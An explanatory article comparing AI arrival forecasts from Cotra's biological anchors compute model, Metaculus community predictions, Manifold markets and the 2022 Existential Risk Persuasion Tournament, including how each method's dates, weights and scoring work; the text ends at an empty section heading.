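# AI arrival dates from compute models, Metaculus, prediction markets and superforecaster tournaments

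## Three ways of dating advanced AI, and how far apart they were in October 2022

AI timelines are forecasts of when some advanced form of artificial intelligence will arrive, usually given as probabilities spread over future years. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, sorts them into expert surveys, in-depth investigations and forecasts by people who forecast regularly. Apart from surveys, the main sources of dates are compute models, open forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and tournaments among selected forecasters. In October 2022 the best-known dates from these sources ranged from 2028 to 2060.

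Forecasts of advanced AI concern either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, or transformative AI (TAI), which is AI whose effect on the world is at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. TAI could arrive without AGI, because a system could transform the economy by complementing human workers while remaining worse than they are at many tasks. A system that passed every test of general ability might also change little for years if it were expensive to run. Both definitions are too vague to settle a bet, so each forecast question has its own test.

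### Models, crowds and tournaments

To build a compute model, a forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train a very capable AI system, then projects how much a developer will be able to buy in each future year. The forecast date is when the amount a developer can buy reaches the amount required. The best-known example is the "biological anchors" report, which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated in 2020. She based her estimates of the requirement on biology, for instance on the computation that a human brain performs over a lifetime. According to Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the main published timelines, her estimates run from about 10^24 to about 10^52 FLOP (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer). That range spans 28 orders of magnitude, so the model can only yield a broad spread of dates.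 Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* nevertheless calls the report the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s.

Metaculus is a forecasting website that is open to anyone, according to The Decoder. Users enter a forecast with a slider, can revise it as often as they like, and earn points for accuracy. The site combines their forecasts into one community prediction. Users don't have to share a model. One may build a spreadsheet while another follows a hunch, and the combined figure doesn't show which methods they used.

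Two Metaculus questions supply most of the crowd dates. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the "weak question", opened in January 2020. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the "general question", opened that August with harder tests. An older version of the weak question was titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, although its text already included the caveat that it set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than a related question about machines matching humans in an adversarial test. In 2022 the dates from the weak and general questions were twelve years apart, so anyone quoting "the Metaculus date for AGI" has to say which question they mean.

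Prediction markets are similar to such platforms. Traders bet on an outcome, and the price serves as the forecast. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, for instance, copies the Metaculus general question and settles by the same criteria.

The tournament that matters most for AI dates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI or on other large-scale risks. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a later report from the same institute, gives the usual entry requirement, counting as superforecasters those who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, plus some very accurate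 forecasters on a public site, Good Judgment Open. XPT participants worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing and competed for prizes for the best explanations.

A good record on elections and oil prices may not carry over to a question about AI in 2060. Hadshar points out that there is little evidence that superforecasters keep their edge on technical subjects or over long horizons. The same doubt applies to Metaculus. Its general record is strong, but in 2022 nobody could yet measure its accuracy on distant AI questions.

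Epoch AI instead divides forecasts into model-based ones, which are the output of an explicit calculation, and judgment-based ones, which are someone's view after taking everything into account. The forecasts from the Metaculus crowd and the XPT superforecasters are both judgment-based. The two classes are not fully separate, because many people read the models before making an overall judgment.

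### What a median date leaves out

People who quote a timeline nearly always quote its median date, the year m by which the forecast gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. If F(t) is the probability that the event has happened by year t, then F(m) = 0.5. The median is only one point on the curve, so it doesn't determine how much of the other 50% falls in the first few years after m and how much in the century after that.

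Epoch AI compared the Metaculus forecast for AGI on 11 October 2022 with the personal forecast that Cotra had published that summer. The medians were close, 2039 for Metaculus and 2040 for Cotra. But the Metaculus crowd gave a 29% chance of arrival by 2030, almost twice Cotra's 15%, which is a large difference for someone deciding what to prepare for this decade.

The Metaculus forecast gave a 29% chance of AGI before 2030, then rose another 21 points to reach its median, or a little over two points a year. Cotra's rose 35 points in ten years, or three and a half a year. By 2050 the two were close, at 63% for Metaculus and 60% for Cotra, but Cotra's reached 90% in 2077 and the Metaculus forecast not until 2193. The Metaculus forecast was probably more spread out partly because it pooled 314 people, some of whom expected AGI almost at once and some not this century, whereas Cotra's was one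 person's view. The far ends of both curves are less reliable than the middle, because Epoch AI filled gaps in the published forecasts by fitting a smooth curve to the points it had.

A median date can mislead readers about the chance of earlier arrival. When Stein-Perlman (2022), *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, reported Cotra's revision, a commenter asked for a title that mentioned the median, or the 15% chance by 2030, so that nobody would conclude that the world was "ok until 2040".

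A forecast is more useful with a range than with a median alone. Metaculus shows the dates at which its forecast reaches 25% and 75% next to the median. XPT participants each gave dates for a 5%, a 50% and a 95% chance, and the published figures are the group's median answer to each. For superforecasters these were 2035, 2060 and 2120. The gap between the last two dates is more than twice the gap between the first two, which is typical of such forecasts because there is a limit to how soon AI can arrive but almost none to how late. This skew makes it important to check whether a site reports a mean or a median. Manifold's page shows an "expected" year, which is a mean, and a modest chance of a very late arrival makes the mean later but hardly changes the median.

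### The dates of 31 October 2022

XPT participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. Hadshar compared the Metaculus medians from that day with the tournament's results and Cotra's August forecast. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, on 30 November, so it did not affect any of these figures.

| Forecaster | Method | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak question | Open platform | First "weakly general" AI system | Median 2028 |
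| Metaculus, general question | Open platform | First "general" AI system, with harder tests | Median 2040 |
| Cotra, personal view | One researcher's judgment, built on a compute model | TAI | Median 2040 |
| XPT superforecasters | Tournament | "Advanced AI" that passes four tests | Median 2060 (90% interval 2035 to 2120) |
| XPT superforecasters | Tournament | Philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% by 2030 |

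Epoch AI classes Cotra's 2040 date as a judgment-based forecast, although she used her biological anchors model to reach it, and lists the model separately with a median of 2052. She had moved her date to 2040 for several reasons, including a lower bar for what would count as transformative. So in October 2022 the published model's date was only eight years earlier than the superforecasters', and the Metaculus crowd's was earlier than both. Astral Codex Ten has since written that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible" and that the discussion now runs from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

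Not all models give early dates. Epoch AI's review also covers models that work from broad historical patterns, such as how long AI research has gone on without success, and that either ignore computation costs or treat them as one input among several. Several of these have medians beyond 2100. The dates near the middle of the century came from models with a detailed account of hardware, spending and algorithms.

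The superforecasters' median of 2060 is later than the others in the table, but it was not unusual for 2022. A survey of 738 machine-learning researchers that year by the research group AI Impacts had a median of 2059, and Hadshar cites earlier surveys with medians between 2060 and 2068. However, such surveys generally concern machines that outperform people at every task, which is harder than passing the four tests in the XPT question. If the superforecasters had been asked the surveys' question, they would presumably have given a later date than the researchers did.

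Experts in the XPT gave earlier dates. Their median for the same "advanced AI" question was 2046, as was the median of the nine AI specialists among them. Samples this small are weak evidence, but the two groups' medians were fourteen years apart even though both answered identical wording in the same tournament over the same months.

The 1% figure comes from a different kind of question, about whether Nick Bostrom, a well-known writer on advanced AI, would affirm that AGI exists by a given year. The superforecasters' probability rose from 1% by 2030 to 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. A straight line between the last two values crosses 50% at about 2077, about 17 years after the same group's median for "advanced AI". For 2030, experts gave 3% and AI specialists gave 9%, but only five specialists answered.

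The weak question's date of 2028 and the superforecasters' date of 2060 are 32 years apart. Definitions explain some of that gap, since the weak question has the easiest tests, but they do not obviously explain the rest. Hadshar reads the XPT question as harder than the Metaculus weak question and easier than the general question. An easier event should come sooner, yet the superforecasters dated theirs twenty years later than the Metaculus crowd dated the harder general question. On this comparison, the difference in definitions makes the disagreement larger than the gap between the dates.

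Ignorance of the other forecasts doesn't explain much either, because XPT teams discussed them. One team noted that Cotra and the Metaculus forecasters had both moved their dates earlier. When it looked, the Metaculus date for the general question was 2043. The team reasoned that its own question should be easier and so have an earlier date, but concluded that the Metaculus community was probably underestimating the difficulty.

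Four months of argument did not produce agreement on the date of advanced AI. The spread of the superforecasters' medians shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among the AI specialists grew by 35%. The superforecasters moved closer to one another but not to the people who disagreed with them. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same about threats to humanity's survival, the tournament's main subject. Neither group materially moved the other, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

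The forecasts disagree a little less than their medians suggest. The superforecasters' 90% interval includes 2040, the date given by Cotra and the general question, so they considered that date early but quite possible. The interval excludes the weak question's 2028. Our World in Data's *AI timelines*, which plotted forecasts from 812 individual AI experts together with the Metaculus forecast and Cotra's study, found no consensus among the experts, who were also very unsure of their own dates. Even so, a 5% chance before 2035 and a 29% chance before 2030 are hard to explain as the same opinion with wider error bars, especially since the 5% is for the easier event.

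A gap like this could have several causes. Calculating a date from hardware costs and pooling people's judgments are different methods, and one may tend to give earlier dates than the other. The questions also define success differently. They may date different events, and the years when a developer can afford the necessary computation, when somebody has a working system and when the economy changes could be far apart. Two people using the same model can enter different numbers for spending, chip prices and better algorithms. Forecasters who agree on all of that may still have different reasons for their forecasts. For example, they may disagree about whether larger versions of current systems would be enough or whether AGI needs a breakthrough that nobody has made yet.

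## How a compute model arrives at a date

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model uses the date when an AI developer can first afford the computation to train a "transformative model" as a proxy for the date when transformative AI (TAI) arrives (Cotra 2020, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*). A transformative model is a single model that would transform the economy if many copies of it were put to work. In an interview about the report (Filan 2021, *Forecasting Transformative AI*), Cotra defined this transformation as a tenfold speed-up in growth, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

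Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to the report, gives several reasons for treating computation as the bottleneck. Many of the designs behind deep learning were decades old but became competitive only when there was enough computing power to run them at scale. The computation in large training runs had grown about 10-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithms for one standard image-recognition task had become only 44 times more efficient since 2012. Unlike data and ideas, computation also has a unit of measurement, the FLOP.

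In the 1990s, some forecasters expected AGI once a computer as powerful as a brain cost $1,000 or $10,000, which gave dates between 2010 and 2030. Cotra told Filan that these dates were too early because they left out the cost of training. A computer that could run the brain's program is no use until somebody finds that program, and training is the search for it. Most of her report is about what training would cost.

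### How much computation training would take

The training requirement distribution gives Cotra's probabilities for how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. She started from the brain, which has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each firing about once a second. Her central assumption is that each firing is equivalent to 1 to 10 FLOP, which comes to about 10^15 FLOP per second. Critics usually suspect that a lot of computation happens inside the neurons. But synapses outnumber neurons by about a thousand to one, so a neuron would have to do more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to dominate the total. Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith looked for such hidden computation and thought most of the candidates implausible.

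She raised her estimate of the brain's computation by a couple of orders of magnitude, because machines designed by people tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts (a camera against an eye, for instance). She then lowered it by about one order of magnitude, because a transformative model would not need every human ability. The resulting model runs on about 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times as much as the brain.

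Training costs far more than running, because the model has to process an enormous number of examples. For models of this size Cotra used the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the FLOP that the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. P is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. She put P at about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the synapses in a brain, by assuming the same rough ratio of computation to parameters as in existing networks. K × P^α is the number of training examples needed. With α at about 0.8, a model twice as large needs about 1.7 times as many examples.

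H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. For a language model that predicts the next word, this takes almost no time. Cotra thought that a model handling customer service calls would need at most a few minutes, the length of a call, and probably much less. A model learning to pick up unfamiliar skills might need months of experience before anyone could score the attempt. H multiplies everything else in the formula, so a horizon of a year requires about 30 million times as much compute as a horizon of a second. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

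She handled it by splitting the estimate into short horizons (up to 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes), medium ones (up to about 12 days) and long ones (up to about 32 years). She also added estimates with a different basis. One of these, the lifetime anchor, starts from the computation one brain performs between birth and age 32, about 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this by about three orders of magnitude, again because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. She still thought the anchor unlikely to be right, partly because machine-learning models need many more examples than people do to learn a comparable skill.

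The evolution anchor is the total computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one was about as complex as a nematode worm, at 10^4 FLOP per second. Over roughly a billion years, that comes to about 10^41 FLOP. The genome anchor is based on a model that runs at the brain's processing speed but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with a horizon of years.

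The weights below are Cotra's probabilities that each anchor is the right guide to the minimum requirement. The medians come from Epoch AI's guide.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Network ten times as demanding as a brain, feedback within minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
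| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Same network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Same network, feedback over months or years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | No estimate | 10% |

The medians come from biology, but the weights are judgment calls, and Cotra presented them that way. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon estimate or a smaller amount of compute would be enough, and could see how someone else might say a third. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected researchers to find ways around the longest feedback times, for example by breaking a long task into parts or rewarding progress along the way. For the final row, she thought 25% was defensible but not 50%. She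 assumed that TAI won't arrive this century if the requirement exceeds all the anchors, so with these weights the model can't give more than 90% by 2100.

One correction lowered the probability of small compute requirements on economic grounds. In 2020 the largest published training run was that of AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, at about 10^23 FLOP and $1 million. If so little computation were enough for transformative AI, some company would presumably have trained it already, or at least made a lot of money trying. Cotra therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP to zero and reduced the probabilities between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller reductions for larger requirements. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one, and hardly changed the others.

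Cotra told Filan that the resulting distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's review gives 28, presumably because it includes more of the extremes. The wide spread was partly intentional. Cotra thought that people had split into two camps. One expected AGI any day because hardware was nearly as powerful as a brain, and the other put it some 70 years off because they thought deep learning would never get there. The anchors fill in the possibilities between these two views.

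### How much a developer can buy

The rest of the model projects three trends from 2025 to 2100, starting with the price of computation. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* gives the report's 2020 figure as about 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Cotra expected the number of FLOP per dollar to double every 2.5 years, reaching 4 × 10^17 in 2025, and to level off after improving by about six orders of magnitude.

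Price trends since 2008 had been slower, closer to a doubling every 3.5 years. Cotra did not want to extend one slow decade over most of a century when a faster trend had lasted much longer and survived several changes of hardware. She also expected a one-off, roughly sixfold gain from chips designed for deep learning. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes her warning that these were the numbers in the report "most likely to be knowably mistaken", since she had not spoken to hardware experts. She trusted them until about 2040 and much less after that.

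Cotra assumed that spending on the most expensive training run would reach $1 billion by 2025, up from a few million in 2020. She based her estimate for 2040 on what a company could raise. The largest technology firms had $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash and were worth about ten times as much, and she thought a firm might borrow 10% to 50% of its value for a project this lucrative. That would give the whole project a budget of hundreds of billions of dollars, including salaries, data and smaller experiments. The final training run might take a tenth to a half of the total, so she settled on $100 billion for 2040.

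If spending grows from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years, it doubles about every 2.3 years. Epoch AI gives the doubling time as 2 years and Hadshar gives it as 2.5. Spending can't grow that fast forever, so Cotra capped the cost of a single run at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, after looking at the Manhattan Project (about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years) and the Apollo programme (about 3.6%, over its four peak years). Once spending reaches the cap, it can only grow with GDP, at about 3% a year.

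Better algorithms reduce the computation that training takes. Cotra's main evidence was an analysis by two OpenAI researchers, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained a series of image classifiers until each matched AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. By 2019 this took 44 times less computation, a halving every 16 months or so. She expected slower progress towards a transformative model, with a halving every two to three and a half years, because researchers can't tune a model that doesn't exist yet the way they tune a classifier against a benchmark. She also limited the total gain and let both the rate and the limit differ between anchors, reasoning that a lower starting requirement leaves less to save. She had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

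### From the parts to a probability

Halving the computation needed has the same effect as doubling the computation available. Algorithmic progress can therefore go on the supply side as a multiplier, and the product is called effective compute:

affordable effective compute in year t = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain

Call this amount E(t), and let R be the unknown training requirement with the algorithms of the starting year. The chance that a transformative model is affordable by year t is then

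Pr(R ≤ E(t))

which is the share of the training requirement distribution that lies at or below E(t). The full model does this for each anchor, since each has its own rate of algorithmic progress, and adds up the results according to the weights. So the distribution stays put while E(t) moves up through it, and the date of any given probability depends on how fast E(t) rises.

The table shows a simplified version, starting in 2025 with a $1 billion run and 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. The FLOP-per-dollar figure is Cotra's 2022 revision, more than nine times the figure her 2020 report implied. Spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each double every 2.5 years, so E(t) grows eightfold in that time. The last column gives the total weight of the anchors whose medians E(t) has reached.

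| Year | Largest run | FLOP per dollar | Algorithmic gain since 2025 | Affordable effective compute (FLOP) | Weight of anchors reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1bn | 3.8 × 10^18 | 1 | 3.8 × 10^27 | 0% |
| 2030 | $4bn | 1.5 × 10^19 | 4 | 2.4 × 10^29 | 5% |
| 2040 | $64bn | 2.4 × 10^20 | 64 | 1.0 × 10^33 | 35% |
| 2045 | $256bn | 9.7 × 10^20 | 256 | 6.4 × 10^34 | 65% |
| 2050 | $1,024bn | 3.9 × 10^21 | 1,024 | 4.1 × 10^36 | 65% |

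The last column moves in jumps because it treats each anchor as a single number. In the real model, each anchor is a broad distribution, and E(t) passes through it gradually. The median is roughly 2044, when E(t) reaches the middle of the medium-horizon anchor, 3 × 10^34 FLOP. By then it has covered the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, which have a combined weight of 35%, and half of the medium-horizon anchor's 30%, for a total of 50%.

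2044 is eight years earlier than the median from Cotra's model in 2020. The newer price accounts for nearly three of those years. Most of the rest presumably comes from limits that the example leaves out, above all the cap on spending. If the US economy was worth about $21 trillion in 2020 and grows at 3% a year, 1% of it in 2050 is about $510 billion, half the cost of the trillion-dollar run in the table. The full model also slows spending before it reaches the cap, and it limits how far prices and algorithms can improve.

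When E(t) grows eightfold every 2.5 years, a tenfold error in the requirement, the price or the starting budget moves the date by less than three years. But most of the spread in the dates comes from the training requirement, because its distribution spans 22 orders of magnitude, or about 60 years of growth at that pace. Growth rates also matter a lot, because errors in them accumulate. If the largest run stayed at $1 billion permanently and the other two trends continued, the median in the example would move from 2044 to about 2054.

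### The model's date and its author's date

With Cotra's best-guess inputs from 2020, the model gives about an 8% probability that the computation is affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to Hadshar. Epoch AI reports almost the same figures, with 10% by 2031 and a median of 2052.

Open Philanthropy cared more about the early part of the curve than about the median. Cotra told Filan that the most important question for its grants was whether TAI had a realistic chance of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If it did, working with today's machine-learning researchers and on today's methods made sense. If TAI was at least 30 years off, slower investments such as education would look better. Holden Karnofsky, one of the organisation's founders, had written in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of TAI within 20 years, by 2036, whereas the model reached 10% in 2031.

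None of these figures was Cotra's own forecast of when TAI will arrive. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for the early years, when something it leaves out, such as regulation, could delay TAI. She thought they were too low for later years, because by then researchers would probably have found ways to build TAI that don't depend on scaling up the methods of 2020. Her personal median in 2020 was 2050, a round number she chose partly to avoid suggesting too much precision. The 2040 date is her 2022 revision of that median.

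She also discouraged people from relying on the exact numbers. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, her post releasing the draft, she described her estimates as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share its key charts on social media. She agreed with Filan that people should have been very uncertain about the date before her report, and added that they should still be very uncertain after it.

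A commenter on her post argued that the framework deserved more confidence than the numbers, and compared it to a climate model. Someone who thinks data will be the bottleneck, for example, can raise the requirement and replace the algorithmic trend with one for data collection. On this view, people should run the model with their own inputs instead of averaging its date with dates from other methods. This is a good argument for using the framework to locate disagreements, but a weaker one for trusting its dates, because a framework that can accommodate almost any view about the requirement can also produce almost any date.

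### What later models changed

Most later compute models still compare the computation that training requires with what a developer can afford, but few base their estimate of that requirement on the brain. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, released in May 2023, derives the requirement from scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors shrink as its training computation grows. Roughly, it extends those laws to the point where even an ideal judge would need a very long passage, such as a scientific paper, to tell the model's writing from a person's. This ties the requirement to measurements of real AI systems, but it assumes that a model able to imitate such writing could also do the work behind it.

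Hadshar reports that, with Epoch AI's default inputs, the Direct Approach gives a median of 2036 for TAI, with a 70% probability by 2050 and 80% by 2100. The median is 16 years earlier than in Cotra's 2020 model, but the probabilities for 2100 are almost the same. The models give similar chances that scaling up current methods won't work this century, and differ mainly in how soon TAI arrives if it does.

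The default inputs also rise faster than Cotra's. Epoch AI started from a largest run of $60 million in 2023, far below her $1 billion for 2025, but assumed spending would grow by 34% to 91% a year, doubling every 1.1 to 2.4 years. Hadshar's tables give two different ranges for algorithmic progress. The slowest rate in either, 0.21 orders of magnitude a year, doubles efficiency in about 1.4 years, while Cotra allowed two or more. Epoch AI based these defaults on past trends and stated that the outputs were not its researchers' overall view, so 2036 is not Epoch AI's own forecast, just as 2052 was not Cotra's.

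Both of these models assume that chips and algorithms improve at rates the forecaster enters, regardless of what AI can do by then. Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, removes that assumption. In his model, AI gradually takes over tasks as effective compute rises, including some in chip and algorithm design, and this speeds up the research that produces the next generation of AI. The growth rates of FLOP per dollar and algorithmic gain therefore depend on E(t), so the forecaster has to simulate the trends step by step instead of drawing them in advance.

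Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model also includes AI speeding up research, within a model of the whole economy. Automation raises output, and higher output pays for more chips and more research. The model therefore calculates spending on computation, which Cotra had to estimate from company balance sheets. Such feedback tends to shorten the time between the later stages of automation. It affects the earliest stages less, because AI has to be fairly capable before it can speed up research by much.

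The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 and revised in August 2026, keeps the feedback but sets the requirement differently. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The forecasters relate this length to effective compute, choose a length at which AI could take over the programming at an AI company, and project when systems will reach it. Researchers can check the task length for every new system, unlike the computation in a nematode. But the forecasters still have to judge how long a task AI must manage before it can replace a company's programmers, much as Cotra had to judge how to weight her anchors.

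## How Metaculus, prediction markets and the 2022 tournament arrive at a date

A compute model's date depends on its inputs, while the dates from Metaculus, the prediction markets and the 2022 tournament (XPT) depend on who takes part, how much each person's forecast counts and what people gain by being right.

### A crowd weighted towards its newest forecasts

A Metaculus user answers a date question with a probability distribution, built from up to five bell-shaped curves that each have their own weight. Someone who thinks current methods will probably produce AGI around 2030, but sees a 40% chance that AGI needs a breakthrough, can put one curve at 2030 with 60% of the weight and a wider one at 2060 with the other 40%.

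The community prediction for a date question is a weighted average of these distributions. If F₁(t) is the probability that the first forecaster gives to arrival by date t, and w₁ is that forecaster's share of the total weight, then the combined probability is

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + w₃F₃(t) + …

and the headline date is the median of this combined curve. Nobody has to believe in that date. Suppose forecasters with 60% of the weight give a 75% chance of AGI by 2033, and the rest give 12.5%. The combined probability is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50%, so the community median is 2033, even though everyone in the first group has an earlier median and everyone in the second has a later one.

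The weights depend only on how recent a forecast is. Metaculus numbers users' latest forecasts from oldest to newest and gives forecast number k a weight proportional to e^√k. In 2026 Metaculus listed about 1,900 forecasters on the general question. If all of them still had active forecasts, the newest 60 or so would have half the total weight, and the oldest 1,700 would together have about a tenth.

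Giving recent forecasts more weight lets the median respond to news within days, even though most forecasters have not returned to update their answers. But the median then mostly reflects the views of the few dozen people who forecast most recently. If a striking new AI system brings back mainly the users it impressed, the date will move earlier than it would if all 1,900 forecasters reconsidered. A disappointing release could have the opposite effect.

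Metaculus leaves bots out of the community prediction by default. Among human users, an AI researcher and a newcomer who forecast on the same day count equally, and neither can gain weight by being more certain. A critic quoted in *Metaculus and medians* complained that "you can't size your bets", so an expert counts no more than somebody who is making it up. The defence is that giving each person one vote and taking the median mostly keeps absurd entries from affecting the result. This matters a lot for questions about dates, where a single entry of 2199 could make the average years later.

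Crowds are most accurate when their members make independent errors. Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question opens so that the first few answers don't influence the rest. On the general question, this seems to have lasted only two days in August 2020, and since then users have been able to see the crowd's date before entering their own. Metaculus acknowledges in its *Scores FAQ* that people could get decent scores by copying the community prediction. The 1,900 forecasts therefore contain less information than 1,900 independent forecasts would.

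### Points for a question that may stay open for decades

Metaculus users earn points that count towards leaderboards and medals, and the site awards cash prizes in its tournaments. When a question resolves, each forecaster gets a score based on the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. For a date question, the score uses the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the actual date. This rule is "proper", meaning that people maximise their expected score by entering what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely expects 28 points from entering 80%, but only 21 from entering 90%, because the penalty for a confident error is so large.

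The site reports the result as a Baseline score, which compares the forecast with a flat distribution over the question's range, and a Peer score, which compares it with everyone else's forecasts. Both are averages over the whole period from the question's opening to its scheduled close. If the question resolves early, every score counts as zero for the remaining time.

The zeros prevent forecasters from cheating, though they look unfair to people who were right. Metaculus gives the example of a question about whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve early only if the answer is yes. If the time remaining after an early resolution didn't count as zero, a forecaster could gain an advantage by entering nearly 100% at the start and switching to a low number near the deadline.

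On an AGI question, zeros for the years between resolution and the scheduled close make up most of the average. Until at least August 2025, the general question was scheduled to close in December 2199, about 179 years after it opened. If AGI arrived in July 2032, the community median in August 2025, the question would have been open for about 12 of those years. A forecaster who averaged 50 points over those 12 years would receive a final score of about 3.

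Forecasters don't receive even those 3 points until the question resolves. According to *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores*, the site counts long-running questions toward medals that cover longer periods, so someone who wants a medal soon has reason to spend the time on something else. Forecasters also get little feedback on long-range forecasts. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight questions for which the site's forecasts from five years before resolution could be scored.

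Proper scoring also works only if forecasters care about their score whenever it comes. Someone who only cares about points in the next ten years will be scored in that time only if AGI arrives, because otherwise the question stays open. They therefore do best by forecasting as though AGI will arrive within ten years, whatever they believe. The resulting bias towards early dates is probably small, because the points are worth so little and most people who answer such a question presumably do so out of interest in AI.

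### The general question's shorter range

A date question needs a range, and all the probability after its last date is combined into a single figure. On Metaculus's general question, the probability of a date after 2199 was 2.7% in a December 2024 copy of the page, 1.7% in February 2025 and 1.4% in August 2025. These figures include forecasts that AGI will never arrive, since the question has no separate option for them.

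By 26 February 2026 the range ended in 2079, according to a copy saved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, and later copies from 2026 give January 2080 as the closing date. Metaculus therefore changed the range between August 2025 and February 2026, and does not appear to have explained why. One plausible reason is that a 180-year range leaves little room on the slider for the 2030s, where most of the probability now is. The weak AGI question still runs to 2200 in a 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki, so Metaculus did not shorten the range of every AGI question.

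The new bound doesn't have to change the median. If forecasters who gave 10% to dates after 2079 still give 10% to "later than 2079", the combined forecast reaches 50% on the same date as before. The median would become earlier only if the site dropped that 10% and scaled up the rest to total 100%. The new median would be the date at which the old forecast reached 45%. On 30 October 2025, a quarter of the probability on Metaculus fell between October 2028 and June 2033, or about five percentage points a year, so the median would move by roughly one year.

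The median was June 2033 on that October day and April 2033 on 26 February. That two-month change is well within the question's ordinary drift. New forecasts could have hidden a larger effect by moving the date later at the same time, but these figures give no reason to think the bound changed the headline date.

Because of the bound, readers can no longer tell whether a forecaster expects AGI in 2090 or never. The bound also affects scores. Twelve years is about a fifth of the period from 2020 to 2080, so the forecaster who would have received 3 points now gets about 10.

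### Markets that report a mean

Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, can buy shares in the year when AGI will arrive. If the price of a 2030 share is 10% of its payout, that implies a 10% chance that AGI will arrive that year. Someone who thinks the chance is 15% can buy shares, which pushes the price up. Unlike on Metaculus, traders who are more confident can stake more money and so have more influence, but those who are often wrong run out of money and lose that influence.

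Manifold's *AGI When?* market uses a demanding conversation test as its criterion and has had about 1.1 million units of play money in trades. According to its description, the market is meant to find the community's median prediction, but the "expected" year shown on the page is the mean. A trader noticed the difference when the page showed 2031. The probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, so the median had to be 2029 or earlier. Another trader explained that the site multiplies each year by its probability and adds up the results.

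A small chance of a very late date can move a forecast's mean by several years. If a market gives a 90% chance to dates that average 2030 and a 10% chance to 2100, its mean is 0.9 × 2030 + 0.1 × 2100 = 2037. If the late 10% moves from 2100 to 2060, the mean falls to 2033 but the median stays the same.

The last year available in *AGI When?* is 2049, which traders treat as "2049 or later", so the site's calculation counts AGI in 2090 as AGI in 2049. That makes the displayed mean earlier than the true mean, though it can still be later than the median. The cutoff also worried a trader who had been betting on late dates and realised they might lose everything if AGI arrived in 2051. Others replied that the final year should cover all later years.

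Manifold's copy of the Metaculus general question, which runs to 2100, had an expected (mean) year of 2036 in April 2025. Metaculus had a median of April 2030 that February. The six-year gap could come entirely from comparing a mean with a median. The Metaculus forecast had quartiles of October 2026 and April 2038. If the dates in the first three quarters of its probability averaged about 2026, 2028 and 2034, and those in the last quarter averaged 2058, which is a guess, its mean would also have been 2036 or 2037.

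Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question has very few traders, apparently 23. Its expected year was 2036.4 in April 2026, up from 2036.0 a year earlier, and total trading was still about 12,000 units of play money. The Metaculus median, by contrast, moved by around three years between February 2025 and February 2026. Manifold's price most likely held steady because almost nobody was trading. A well-informed trader could have moved it, but had little to win from so few opponents.

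### What it costs to wait for the payout

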